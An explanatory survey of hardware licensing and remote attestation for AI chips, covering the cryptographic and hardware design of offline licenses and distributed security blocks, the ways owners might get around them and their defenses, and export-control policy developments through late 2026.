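# Security of Hardware Licensing and Attestation for AI Chips

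## What chip licenses and attestation are for, and how they use cryptography

Chip licensing and remote attestation are two ways of keeping some control over an AI chip after its sale. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for training and running AI systems. A licensed chip stops working or slows down unless it regularly receives a new digital permission. In remote attestation, a device produces a signed statement that a distant party can check, covering the device's identity and its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs it). Both are hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning functions built into a chip or its enclosure that report on or limit the chip's use.

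Everyday products already have similar functions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists several examples, including iPhones blocking unauthorized applications and Google remotely checking that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. The report warns that commercial versions seldom have to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. An AI chip under an export rule may face such an attacker, because the person with a motive to defeat the mechanism is often the chip's owner.

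### The problem after the sale

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor officials at the Department of Commerce had a reliable way to know who held a chip after export. Enforcement depended on an official list of banned buyers. A smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler founded a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* mentions a larger, $160 million operation that the US Department of Justice shut down.

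In January 2026, the US government reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, while Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about how far the United States will go to influence what happens to chips after they are shipped.

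Advocates claim three purposes for chip licenses and attestation, the first of which is enforcing export controls. A smuggled chip would become useless when its license expired, and officials could detect a diverted chip if it had to prove its rough location. Advocates also make a commercial argument. CNAS says that officials apply the controls to everyone, including harmless buyers, because they cannot tell users apart, and that better knowledge would permit narrower rules. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They think such mechanisms could help governments avoid extending controls to more countries, but that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting existing ones.

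Licensing could also make stolen chips useless. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) argues that a thief has no way to renew the license, so the chip runs for a short while and then stops. This is probably the least demanding of the purposes, since a lock can deter theft without being unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs more than the chip is worth to the thief.

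The third purpose, verifying agreements between states, is much more demanding. The potential cheat is a government, which may have its own chip industry. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes that rival states hesitate to restrict their own AI development without assurance that the other side is doing the same. Ordinary inspection would reveal military and commercial secrets, and no inspector is trusted by every major power. A mechanism inside the chips could do the inspector's job. For instance, it could let a state prove that it trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact number.

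### Permission going in, evidence coming out

A license goes from an authorizer to a chip. The authorizer is the body whose key signs licenses, such as a regulator, a chipmaker or several parties together. The chip runs if the license is valid, and halts or slows down if it isn't. An attestation is evidence that goes from the chip to an outside verifier. It has no effect on the chip, so someone has to read the evidence and act on it, for example by opening an investigation or refusing the next sale. Both are tokens, which are short pieces of data that a chip accepts as permission or a verifier accepts as proof.

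Chips can be licensed without a live connection. An offline license is a signed message that lets one chip do a fixed amount of work, and the owner can carry it to an isolated data center on a storage device. The authorizer then learns nothing about the work, and it doesn't learn where the chip is unless it asks for that information separately.

Licenses and attestation can support each other. CNAS treats the license as a way to enforce legally required verification when a chip's user refuses it. Petrie would have chips attest that they have used up their old licenses before a regulator issues more, so that owners cannot stockpile them. Nvidia's location-tracking software is a recent example of attestation without a license. It relies on the security features of the company's AI chips to help prevent smuggling, according to a Reuters report relayed by PC Gamer.

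### The cryptographic parts

Both kinds of token depend on keys, which are large numbers that control a cryptographic calculation. With a symmetric key, the two parties hold the same secret. For example, a chip that shares a key with its authorizer might send out the number 7301. The authorizer encrypts the number with the key and returns the result, and the chip does the same encryption and compares the two results. If they match, the reply came from someone who holds the key. However, an owner who extracts the key from the chip can write licenses for it. A designer who chooses symmetric keys should therefore give each chip a different one, so that a key extracted from one chip can't be used to license the others.

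Public-key cryptography lets a chip check licenses without storing that secret. It uses two mathematically related keys, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. A regulator might lock its private key in a vault while the chipmaker copies the public key into a million chips. An engineer who extracted the public key from one of those chips could use it to check licenses but not to write them.

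The authorizer uses its private key to produce a digital signature. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the numbers are small enough to work through by hand. The authorizer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 private. To sign the message "4", it raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check the signature, the chip raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. If the owner changes the message to "5" but keeps the same signature, the check still gives 4, which doesn't match, so the chip rejects the license.

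In the toy version, anyone can see that 33 is 3 times 11 and use those factors to work out the private number, 7. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which no known method can factor in a practical time on ordinary computers. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm does the same job as RSA. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses it partly because engineers have built very compact circuits for it.

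A signature proves who approved a message but not when, so an owner could record a valid license and keep reusing it. A nonce, a number used once, prevents this. For example, the chip might generate the nonce 7301 at start-up and accept only a license that the authorizer has signed for 7301. At the next start-up it generates 2946 and rejects the old license. Real nonces must be long enough not to repeat by accident. Petrie calculates that a random 128-bit nonce would match one of 36 trillion earlier licenses with a probability of about 1 in 10^25. For attestation, the verifier chooses the nonce and the chip signs it along with its report, so an owner cannot hide a recent modification by submitting an older report.

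With public-key cryptography, licensing and attestation have different weaknesses. A chip needs no secret of its own to check licenses, but it must hold a private key to sign attestations, and the machine containing that key belongs to the person being checked. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if the owner could read the key, they could copy it to a second chip elsewhere, which would then answer location checks as if it were the first.

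### The hardware parts

Signatures help only if the chip checks them, and secure boot is the usual way to ensure that it does. When the chip powers on, it verifies the chipmaker's signature on the firmware before running it. If an owner deletes the code that requires a license, the altered firmware no longer matches its signature, and the chip will not start. The circuit that makes this first check is part of the root of trust, the part of the chip that must work correctly for all its other security checks to be reliable.

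Secure boot alone doesn't block old firmware, because old firmware also has a genuine signature. Suppose version 6 has a flaw that lets users skip the license check, and version 7 fixes it. If an owner reinstalls version 6, it will still pass secure boot. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase. Once the counter reaches 7, the chip won't load version 6. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100, which lists both secure boot and rollback protection. This is his main reason for thinking that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips.

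The counter can be stored in one-time-programmable fuses so that nobody can set it back. These are microscopic elements that a chip can switch once, permanently, from 0 to 1. An antifuse does the same by creating an electrical connection instead of breaking one. Four fuses that read 0000 can change to 1000 and then to 1100, but never back. Each step uses up a fuse, so the method suits events that happen rarely. Petrie estimates that a circuit that used one antifuse bit for each daily license would need about 2,000 of them for five years. Existing chips may have far fewer to spare; in an earlier paper, he guessed that they have tens or hundreds of unused bits.

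A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor in which a program can run without the machine's operator reading its data or changing its results. A regulator could use one to run a confidential safety test on a company's model. The regulator would see the score but not the model, and the company could not see the test questions and train for them. O'Gara and colleagues consider such environments promising for attestation, but stress that the physical security of today's versions does not address an untrusted operator with unsupervised access to the hardware.

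### From a forum post to circuit designs

An early version of the idea appeared in *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong on 4 June 2023. The post noted that Nvidia already used driver licensing to steer data centers toward its more expensive products. (A driver is the software through which a computer operates a device; a GPU is the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI.) The post suggested strengthening that arrangement with hardware authentication, so that only properly signed drivers would run, and using it for regulation.

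In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, asked for hardware-based solutions that might exempt chips from those controls. On 8 January 2024 the think tank CNAS published a report proposing a hardened security module on every high-end data center chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or out of date, or if it lacked a required license. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the work. On 18 January the RAND Corporation, another think tank, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. According to its abstract, as copied from RAND's page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the report analyzes threats, routes of attack and protective measures.

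Both reports covered a range of mechanisms. In an April 2024 paper, Petrie focused on one of them, offline licensing, and worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver. He accepted weaker protection against physical attack so that the mechanism could be deployed sooner, and hoped deployment might take a year.

The next group of proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), involved more ambitious hardware and a later date. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that rules for AI need some assurance of compliance. A full interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, followed on 23 August 2024. It proposed sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, programmable processor that controls everything going in and out. New rules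 would take effect only if a set number of authorized parties, possibly including several states, signed them. The team was also building a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, but did not claim it would meet the full security requirements.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part successor, published in 2025. The overview makes attestation the main function and on-chip enforcement optional. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers the engineering, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) covers agreements between states. In September 2025 Petrie returned to the off-switch. He worried that firmware licensing depends on single points of failure, so he proposed spreading thousands of security blocks across each chip. A security block is a small circuit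 that checks licenses itself and gates one function the chip needs.

### Four ways to fail

These designs differ but share basic weaknesses, one of which is that an attacker may guess a key. The attacker may need only enough computing power and a public key or a few recorded tokens, without access to the chip or the authorizer's vault. A 20-bit secret has 1,048,576 possible values, which an ordinary computer can try in moments, and each further bit doubles the number. A mathematical shortcut can also make the search unnecessary, as factoring 33 did in the toy signature. The damage depends on whose key the attacker finds. An attacker with the authorizer's private key could license every chip that accepts its signatures.

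An attacker who steals a signing key can forge signatures without breaking the cryptography. The chipmaker's firmware-signing key is as valuable a target as the authorizer's private key, since its holder could sign firmware that has no license check. Petrie notes that a dishonest employee could do this without taking the key out of the building. To protect the regulator's key, he proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, and his later paper adds separate keys for different batches of chips. A chip's own attestation key is less valuable because it only lets an attacker impersonate that chip.

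An attacker can also bypass the check without attacking any keys. Even if the cryptography is flawless, a firmware bug may skip it, a tampered meter may undercount the work done, or a brief disturbance of the supply voltage may cause an error in the circuit during the check. Most physical attacks of this kind require skill, equipment and possession of the chip. Petrie gives priority to stopping scalable attacks, which work on many chips at little extra cost per chip once someone has developed them. An attack that requires delicate work on each chip is of little use to a smuggler who needs thousands.

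The last weakness is that the authorizer can be deceived or can abuse its power. A false application can produce a valid license, and the smuggler with 2,400 chips in Malaysia had already fooled inspectors. With licensing, the authorities could still have stopped renewals once they found the chips gone. But an authorizer that can stop renewals can also shut off legitimate users. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could overreach with this power and that it would attract outside attackers. They cite the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s with a built-in back door for government agencies, which never came into wide use after public criticism and the discovery of technical weaknesses. Requiring several independent signatures makes it harder for any one authorizer to abuse its power, but it does less against deception, since signatories who all rely on the same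 false application will all sign.

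## How an offline license is issued, checked and used up

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a license that turns on one chip for a fixed amount of use. The license works the same for AI training as for weather forecasting, and it doesn't limit how many chips an owner connects. Petrie left out such restrictions so that licensing could be introduced quickly through a firmware update. More secure hardware could follow in two to four years and accept the same licenses, so the authorizer wouldn't have to change its procedures.

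### The contents of a license

A license is a small file that contains three numbers and a signature. The device ID identifies the only chip that may use the license. The license ID is a serial number that lets the chip recognize a license it has already used. The allowance is the amount of use the license permits. The authorizer signs all three together, so an owner who increases the allowance invalidates the signature.

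Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular electronic pulses that synchronize a processor's circuits. His example license permits 10^15 of them. A chip running at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, uses them up in about 6.8 days. At half that speed the license would last nearly two weeks, but the chip would do about half as much work each day.

Engineers could instead meter energy, the use of particular arithmetic circuits or the volume of data moving between chips. These options come from a list that O'Gara and colleagues adapt from the RAND report. Some of these measurements would reveal more about the work. Heavy traffic between chips, for example, suggests that the owner is training or running a model across many of them.

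Petrie prefers clock cycles because they closely track hours of use, which are easy to write rules about, and because every AI chip can count them. Chips probably also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. He only wants to turn chips on or off, so he doesn't need a more informative measure. Clock cycles would suit an arms-control treaty less well, because newer chips do more arithmetic in each cycle. A limit on the arithmetic used to train a model would therefore need a different conversion for every type of chip.

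The license has no expiry date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a license could include one, but a chip can enforce a date only if it has a clock that the owner can't set back. Petrie's design needs no such clock, but an unused license stays valid indefinitely.

### From the application to the halt

Suppose a cloud company owns a chip with device ID 5501, has used 37 licenses on it and needs another. In the simplest version, the company sends the device ID to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The regulator may ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. If the regulator approves, it signs license 38 and passes it to the chipmaker, whose servers distribute it. Petrie would keep the chipmaker out of the decision because it could get bad publicity for refusing a customer.

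The chip looks for a license at start-up, once secure boot has verified the firmware. It makes four checks on license 38:

1. The device ID in the license must be 5501.
2. The license ID must be larger than 37, the largest the chip has used so far.
3. The allowance must be reasonable. A negative number, for instance, fails.
4. The signature must match the contents of the license and the regulator's public key.

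The second check must reject a license ID that is equal to the last one used, as well as any lower ID. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any license ID lower than the last one it used. Read literally, that rule would let the owner use license 37 repeatedly. Petrie's rule also means that licenses work only in order, so if the company loads license 40 by mistake, licenses 38 and 39 become unusable.

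For the fourth check, the chip needs a copy of the regulator's public key that the owner can't replace. Otherwise the owner could substitute their own public key and sign their own licenses. Petrie puts the regulator's key inside the firmware, where the chipmaker's signature protects it. The scheme therefore depends on two private keys, the regulator's and the chipmaker's.

If license 38 fails a check, the chip reports that it has no license and does no computing until it receives one. If the license passes, the chip first records that it has used license 38 and then adds 10^15 cycles to its meter. The company can use the chip while the meter counts down. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for license 39. Petrie suggests storing several licenses on the chip so that an honest owner's work doesn't stop before the next one arrives.

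The company loses whatever is left on the meter when it switches the chip off. If it does so on the third day, it loses about four days of use. To preserve the balance, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but the owner could not. With ordinary memory, an owner could save a copy of a full meter and restore it whenever the balance ran low.

The halt doesn't have to be total. O'Gara and colleagues mention slowing the chip down or restricting one function, such as memory transfers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their later flexHEG devices could always permit a basic set of safe actions. A partial halt would reduce the harm to a legitimate owner whose renewal arrived late, but would also leave a smuggler with a partly useful chip.

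An operator with 100,000 chips would use about 14,700 licenses a day if each license covered 10^15 cycles. Software could handle most of this work, since one decision about the owner can cover all of its chips. However, O'Gara and colleagues list the checking of licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips and the right size for each license as open research questions.

### How spare fuses limit the length of a license

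The chip must keep a record of which licenses it has used, even with the power off, and the owner must not be able to erase it. Petrie proposes storing this record in the same kind of one-time-programmable fuses that hold the firmware version. Each license permanently switches one fuse, so the number of spare fuses limits how many licenses a chip can ever use.

If a chip has 100 spare bits, which is within Petrie's guess of tens or hundreds, each license must cover a little over 18 days for the chip to last five years. With only 10 bits, each must cover about six months. The example license of 10^15 cycles is too short in both cases. A chip that ran continuously on such licenses would use up 100 bits in less than two years and 10 bits in 68 days.

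The table extends this calculation. The last column assumes the authorizer stops renewals just after the chip starts a new license, while the owner still has one more unused license.

| Spare fuse bits | Length of each license for a five-year life | Allowance at 1.7 GHz | Longest use after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 2.7 × 10^16 cycles | 1 year |
| 100 | 18 days | 2.7 × 10^15 cycles | 37 days |
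| 268 | 6.8 days | 10^15 cycles | 2 weeks |
| 1,826 | 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 cycles | 2 days |

Longer licenses save fuses but delay revocation. If an inspector discovers that a shipment has vanished, the authorizer can refuse further licenses, but the smuggler can keep using those already issued. A delay of 37 days would probably still ruin the smuggling business, because buyers expect to use the chips for years, but revocation that slow would be far less useful in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" with which governments could halt large-scale AI development. If the pause took a month or more to take effect, it would not stop a training run due to finish within a week.

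Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse. A chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so each restart requires a new license and uses up another fuse. For example, if a chip with 100 spare fuses and 18-day licenses restarts once a month, it finishes one license each month and loses the rest of a second at the restart. At two fuses a month, it runs out after 50 months, short of the planned five years. A designer would need to issue longer licenses or reserve some fuses for power cuts and maintenance.

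### Ways around the license and the defenses against them

Without rollback protection, an owner could avoid licensing by installing firmware released before licensing was introduced. The chipmaker must therefore raise the minimum firmware version number stored in the chip, and the authorizer needs evidence that this has happened. Petrie suggests the chip report the number in a signed attestation. He doesn't know whether existing attestation reports include it, but hopes chipmakers could add it.

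The defense is weaker against a bug in the licensing firmware. The minimum version rises only when the owner installs the fix, so an owner who wants to keep the bug can use the flawed version indefinitely. Refusing to renew the license would not force the owner to update, because the chip no longer needs a license. Petrie recommends thorough testing before each release. The security module that CNAS proposes would force users to install the fix.

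An owner might also try to use one license repeatedly. If the chip kept its record of used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner could erase the record. The chip could sign the record to detect changes, but the owner could save a signed copy before using license 38 and restore it afterward, and its signature would still be valid. Recording used licenses in fuses prevents this because nobody can return a blown fuse to its earlier state.

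Sharing one license among many chips would be more damaging, since a license approved for one chip could be used to run a whole warehouse of them. The device ID prevents this only if owners can't change it. For chips that have secure memory but no permanent ID, Petrie proposes that each chip generate a random ID and store it in that memory. The owner can read this ID, which is needed to apply for a license, but can't change it.

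An owner who expects a refusal next year can stockpile valid licenses now, without forging anything. An authorizer that issues one week-long license per chip each week limits the problem, but an owner who left a chip switched off for six months could still save about 26 licenses. Petrie's remedy, an attestation that the chip has used its old licenses, works only if the chip has a private key that its owner can't read. The authorizer must also leave honest owners some reserve, and each license in that reserve delays revocation further.

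The remaining weak points are the meter and the halt. A meter that undercounts by half doubles the length of every license. Since an owner might interfere with a meter's wiring, Petrie would have the chip take several readings and compare them. A mismatch should carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance, because otherwise the owner could keep trying until an attempt worked. The penalty would also fall on an honest owner whose meter was faulty.

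The chip must also compare the meter with the allowance often enough to stop on time. Petrie suggests tying this check to operations that happen frequently and are hard to disable, so that an owner can't avoid it by running the chip in an unusual way. He says only that the defenses for the halt itself depend on how a chipmaker builds it. O'Gara and colleagues also call for more research into how owners could get around such restrictions on current chips. This gap is serious because even a license with an unforgeable signature can't limit use if the owner can keep the chip running after the allowance is gone. Petrie's 2025 proposal, which moves the license check into dedicated circuits across the chip, is partly a response to this weakness.

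He rates firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory for used licenses as high in importance, and attestation, redundant meters and tamper protection as medium. This ranking fits his aim of stopping cheap attacks that spread easily. A firmware bug or a changeable device ID could unlock thousands of chips at once, whereas most interference with a meter requires work on each chip.

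### Asking for permission at every start-up

Petrie also describes a variant for chips with no secure memory to spare. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing a fresh nonce. The owner sends the request to the regulator, which signs and returns it if the chip is on its approved list. The chip verifies the signature and runs for a set amount of work before making another request.

The chip no longer has to keep a record of old licenses, because a license signed for one nonce is not valid for another. This removes the limit that fuses impose, so an authorizer could issue daily or even hourly licenses and cut off a smuggled chip much sooner. The variant also prevents stockpiling, since nobody can obtain a signature on a number that the chip has not yet generated. The chip needs a good source of random numbers, because if it repeated a nonce, it would accept an old license again.

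How inconvenient the variant is depends on the owner's network. In a connected data center, software could exchange the messages in moments, and the owner would notice only if the regulator's server failed. In an isolated data center, a technician using ordinary offline licenses can bring in several months' supply on a storage device and load another license after each restart. With the variant, the technician has to carry the requests out after the restart and bring the answers back before the chips can work. If a power cut stopped 10,000 chips, one storage device could hold all the requests, but the chips would sit idle until the technician returned.

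Shorter licenses would also make such trips more frequent. An isolated site would probably want licenses that last for weeks, which would make revocation much slower. The variant therefore best suits connected cloud companies, and an authorizer has other ways to monitor those companies and enforce compliance.

### What Nvidia's public documents reveal

Petrie had no access to the internal design of an AI chip, so he relied mainly on Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which describes a separate security device that handles secure boot and rollback protection. He infers that the product must contain secure memory that survives a loss of power, since rollback protection requires storing the minimum firmware version. That would give the H100 every feature he ranks as highly important.

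The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that some secure memory exists. Petrie notes that he can't tell how much of it is free. Firmware versions change perhaps a few times a year, so a chipmaker could provide enough fuses to record them and have almost none left for licenses. In that case Nvidia would have to use very long licenses or the start-up variant.

Petrie roughly estimates that the change would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, but says the difficulty depends on design details that chipmakers don't publish. He wants independent researchers to attack the finished system, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security. He also suggests paying people who find flaws and report them privately.

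Owners of chips already in use would also have to be persuaded to install firmware that restricts those chips. Petrie suggests a legal requirement, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives might work on a cloud company that plans to buy more chips, but a smuggler would have no reason to install the update. A firmware scheme would therefore mainly govern new chips and the existing chips of cooperative owners. CNAS suggests a similarly limited start, with early firmware licenses as an extra precaution on planned exports to places where diversion is likely.

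### What chipmakers have built so far

As far as public reports show, no chipmaker had announced or tested this kind of licensing for AI chips by early December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, still treats metering on the chip as a proposal and cites an estimate that wide deployment would take four more years after development. Sharma's newspaper column *'Kill switch'* (2026) notes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

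Chinese regulators, however, have claimed that Nvidia has mature technology to locate and remotely disable its chips. They cited unnamed American experts when they summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., rejected both kill switches and built-in tracking that August, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. He argued that attackers would target such features and that central control would be especially dangerous for chips used in hospitals and aircraft.

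Reber's objection applies only partly to an offline license. The chip doesn't accept shutdown commands, so a hacker can't switch it off by sending one. But a hacker who disabled the authorizer's signing system for long enough would stop every chip whose owner ran out of licenses. A larger reserve of licenses gives the authorizer more time to recover, but also slows revocation.

Nvidia has since moved further on location tracking than on licensing. On 30 November 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The software reports on chips but does not limit how much they are used.

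Congress has also focused on chip location. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and notify the government of suspected diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). It would not let anyone disable a diverted chip (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense legislation, which Congress still had to pass (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

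Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, proposed time-limited licenses for AI chips in a May 2025 talk. He now plans a 2027 bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. It is unclear from that description whether a chip that never connects to a network, the case Petrie's design handles, would need a license.

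### Licenses that unlock features for a fee

Chipmakers already use licenses to sell processor features. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. This is evidence that a chipmaker can sell hardware with some functions locked and issue licenses for them afterward.

Feature licensing is much weaker evidence that licensing can enforce an export rule. A customer who defeats a feature lock gains one extra function on a processor they could already use, so the attack is worth at most the price of that function, whereas a smuggler who defeats an operating license gains the use of the whole chip. The seller of a feature can tolerate some cheating as long as most customers find it easier to pay. An export authority may be dealing with a few determined buyers who were never going to pay or apply, and whom it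 can't easily take to court.

If an operating license doesn't arrive, the owner can't use the chip until it does, whereas a failed feature license only takes away an optional extra. The owner runs this risk at every renewal, because an operating license is useful to the authorizer only if it keeps expiring. A feature that the customer buys outright needs to be unlocked only once.

Petrie also compares licensing with the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. He expects licensing to be simpler to build, because the firmware wouldn't have to recognize what kind of work a chip was doing. That supports his short development estimate but has little bearing on security, since even a simple meter has to withstand tampering by an owner who can open the machine.

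## Locks spread across thousands of places on a chip

In a firmware licensing scheme, one program checks the license and then either lets the whole chip run or halts it. An attacker who bypasses that check can use the whole chip, however strong the signature is.

Moving the check to a separate security chip doesn't solve the problem, because the security chip still has to send the processor a signal that means "cleared to run". A commenter called robo made this point on LessWrong, in a thread that appears in *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*. An attacker could record the signal and replay it to the processor later, without the security chip. To prevent this, something inside the processor has to make each signal work only once.

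Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of security blocks inside the processor. Each block makes its own nonce, checks its own license and keeps its own count of remaining use. A defender usually has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that this design reverses that disadvantage, because the attacker has to defeat a great many blocks without damaging the chip.

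### One block from power-on to power-off

Every block contains a small circuit that the chip needs to work correctly. In some blocks, it might be a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. In others, it might perform additions. If a switch stops working, packets don't reach their destinations and the chip's results are wrong. Petrie places this circuit right next to the security circuitry, so anyone who tampers with the security circuitry risks breaking the function too.

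When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the switch doesn't work. The block generates a random nonce. A small controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for each nonce, and the controller delivers each license to the right block. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which is wired into the chip. If the signature is genuine and matches the current nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and the switch starts working.

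The allowance falls by one each time the switch handles a packet, and the switch stops if the allowance reaches zero before another license arrives. At 1.7 gigahertz, a switch that handled one packet in every clock cycle would need an allowance of about 7.3 × 10^13 to run for half a day. Because the block counts operations rather than hours, a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps its allowance. A busy block runs out sooner than a quiet one, so the authorizer would have to give busy blocks larger allowances or accept that the busiest block determines when the chip stops.

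Switching off the power resets every block's allowance to zero, so the owner can't save a full allowance and restore it later. Unlike in Petrie's firmware design, restarts don't use up fuses. However, every block needs a new license after each restart, so an isolated data center faces the same wait for a technician as with the start-up variant of the firmware scheme.

The design doesn't require a trusted controller, because an owner who tampers with it can lose or delay licenses but can't get a false one accepted. The authorizer also doesn't need to reach the chip to turn it off. Petrie considers this essential because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and shield it from outside signals.

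### How much of the chip the blocks would take up

Petrie estimates the size of a block from its largest part, the circuit that checks signatures. He uses a figure of about 9,000 logic gates, the basic units of a digital circuit. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

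The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs*, which describes a processor of 8,958 gates for a 163-bit key. *Prove You Owned Me* (2022) cites another 163-bit processor that takes about 12,000 gates and gives 80 bits of security, meaning the best known attack takes about 2^80 steps. A larger security margin would need a longer key and probably a larger circuit. *A Survey on Hardware Implementations of Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems* (2017) lists a 283-bit design with only 4,300 gates, but it is a coprocessor, which does part of the work for another processor, so it isn't a complete license checker.

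Petrie's conclusion would hold even if a stronger checker took 30,000 gates, because 10,000 blocks would still use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors. The check is also fast enough. Checking a signature requires performing the main calculation twice, and the 8,958-gate processor takes 285,000 clock cycles each time. Even at 100 megahertz, far slower than an AI chip, the two calculations would take about 6 milliseconds, and each block would check a signature perhaps twice a day.

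### How likely a nonce is to repeat

The blocks keep no record of used licenses, so an owner could reuse an old license if its nonce came up again.

Petrie's estimate of this risk contains an arithmetical slip. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with each block using two licenses a day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 365 × 5 = 3.65 × 10^12

His paper gives 36 × 10^12, ten times as many, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference because there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches an old license is about 1 in 10^26 with the smaller number of licenses and 1 in 10^25 with the larger.

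An attacker could restart chips to get new nonces and try again. But even if all 10,000 blocks on all million chips generated a nonce every second for a year, the chance of a single match would be about 1 in 30 million.

These figures assume the nonces are truly random. Suppose a fault left only 32 unpredictable bits in each nonce, which allows about 4.3 billion values. The owner of 1,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would receive 20 million licenses a day. After about seven months, the owner would have as many licenses as there are possible nonces, and most new nonces would match a license already collected. Petrie defends against this by combining random bits from several sources, so that the result stays unpredictable as long as one source does.

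### The earlier idea of toll units

The LessWrong commenter robo had already sketched a similar design. Nvidia would give its chips away and charge for their use, and "toll units" in dozens, hundreds or thousands of places on the chip would block signals unless the customer had paid. Each payment would buy, for example, 10^15 more operations.

To authenticate a payment, a toll unit generates a secret number, encrypts it with its own public key and sends the result to Nvidia. Only Nvidia has the private key needed to decrypt the number and send it back. The unit must keep the number secret while it waits, because an attacker who read it inside the chip could answer without Nvidia's help. Petrie's security blocks send their nonces openly and wait for a signature, so reading a nonce doesn't help an attacker. However, each toll unit has its own key, so a stolen private key would not unlock the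 others.

In the comment, robo acknowledged that an attacker might fix the random number generator or the counter at a constant value, or run a wire around the toll unit. The aim was to make each of these attacks require precise changes to nanometer-scale parts. A crude version might not achieve this, because a smear of solder across the whole counter could hold it permanently at its highest value. Designers would have to arrange the circuit so that a smear blocked the chip instead.

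Cale replied that he would rather have the chip run signed code than build all the logic in advance, because Nvidia could then send out new restrictions. Petrie's blocks are fixed circuits, so an owner can't reinstall an old, flawed version, as they could with firmware, but the chipmaker also can't repair a flaw in a chip it has already sold.

In reply to a different post by Cale, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov also suggested placing several checking circuits around a chip. He thought replay would be the harder problem, because the chip would need a clock or counter that the owner couldn't reset. Random nonces avoid that requirement.

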